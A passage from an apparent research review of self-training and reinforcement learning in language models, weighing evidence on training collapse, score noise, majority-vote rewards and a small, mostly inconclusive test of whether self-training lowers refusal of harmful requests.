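The size of the collapse is uncertain. In the same test, the model without a penalty ended its first run at 6% and began the second at 63%, although the second run supposedly continued from the first. In the ten-run chains, Lin measures collapse as the gap between a run's highest score and its last, which averaged about 17 points with both REINFORCE and GRPO. The highest of many noisy scores overstates a model's ability, as in the optimizer's curse. If a model's ability stayed constant and each of 20 scores had an independent error with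 a standard deviation of 9 points, the highest would still exceed the last by about 17 points on average. Repeatedly scoring a frozen model would have shown how much of the gap was noise. Lin also reports that models averaged 12.3% in one evaluation of Python problems after five REINFORCE runs and 41.5% in another.

Xu and colleagues recorded a collapse that noise cannot explain. When they used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning on the training problems for the AIME test, all three runs ended in runaway repetition, one of them after a single round. In another run, a developer watching only the training labels would have thought training was going well, because the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% from one round to the next. Between the same two rounds, the share of test answers cut off by the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

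When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models only on majority answers, the models did not collapse. This fits Le Roux and colleagues' finding that training becomes unstable when it lowers the probability of failed answers without a limit. Reinforcement learning with the same reward was also stable on the problems of medium difficulty, so the reward alone does not cause the collapse. Xu and colleagues did not try smaller training steps, which might have prevented the collapse.

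### Behavior other than problem-solving

Apart from *Llama 2*, these records concern mathematics or code, and almost all of them measure whether answers are correct. A filter for honesty or harmlessness has no answer key, so it makes more mistakes, some of them systematic. The effects of a perfect filter on problem-solving are therefore a poor guide to how an error-prone filter affects a model's manner or values. *Llama 2* used a reward model trained on human preferences, which is closer to alignment practice, but it reports the fewest measurements.

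Few of the experiments changed only the filter. Tong and colleagues came closest by keeping the generator, problems and number of examples the same, but they tested only mathematics. The other studies also changed the content of the examples, the source of the answers or the training method.

Xu and colleagues measured a safety behavior once, by asking models from different stages of self-training to help with harmful requests and counting refusals. With 10 requests, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points, which would match other reports that self-training weakens safety. They then ran the test three times with 50 requests on the same saved models. For the model trained on majority votes, refusals changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second change was statistically significant on its own, but neither of the other runs confirmed it. The test could reliably detect only changes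 of about 11 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller loss of safety.
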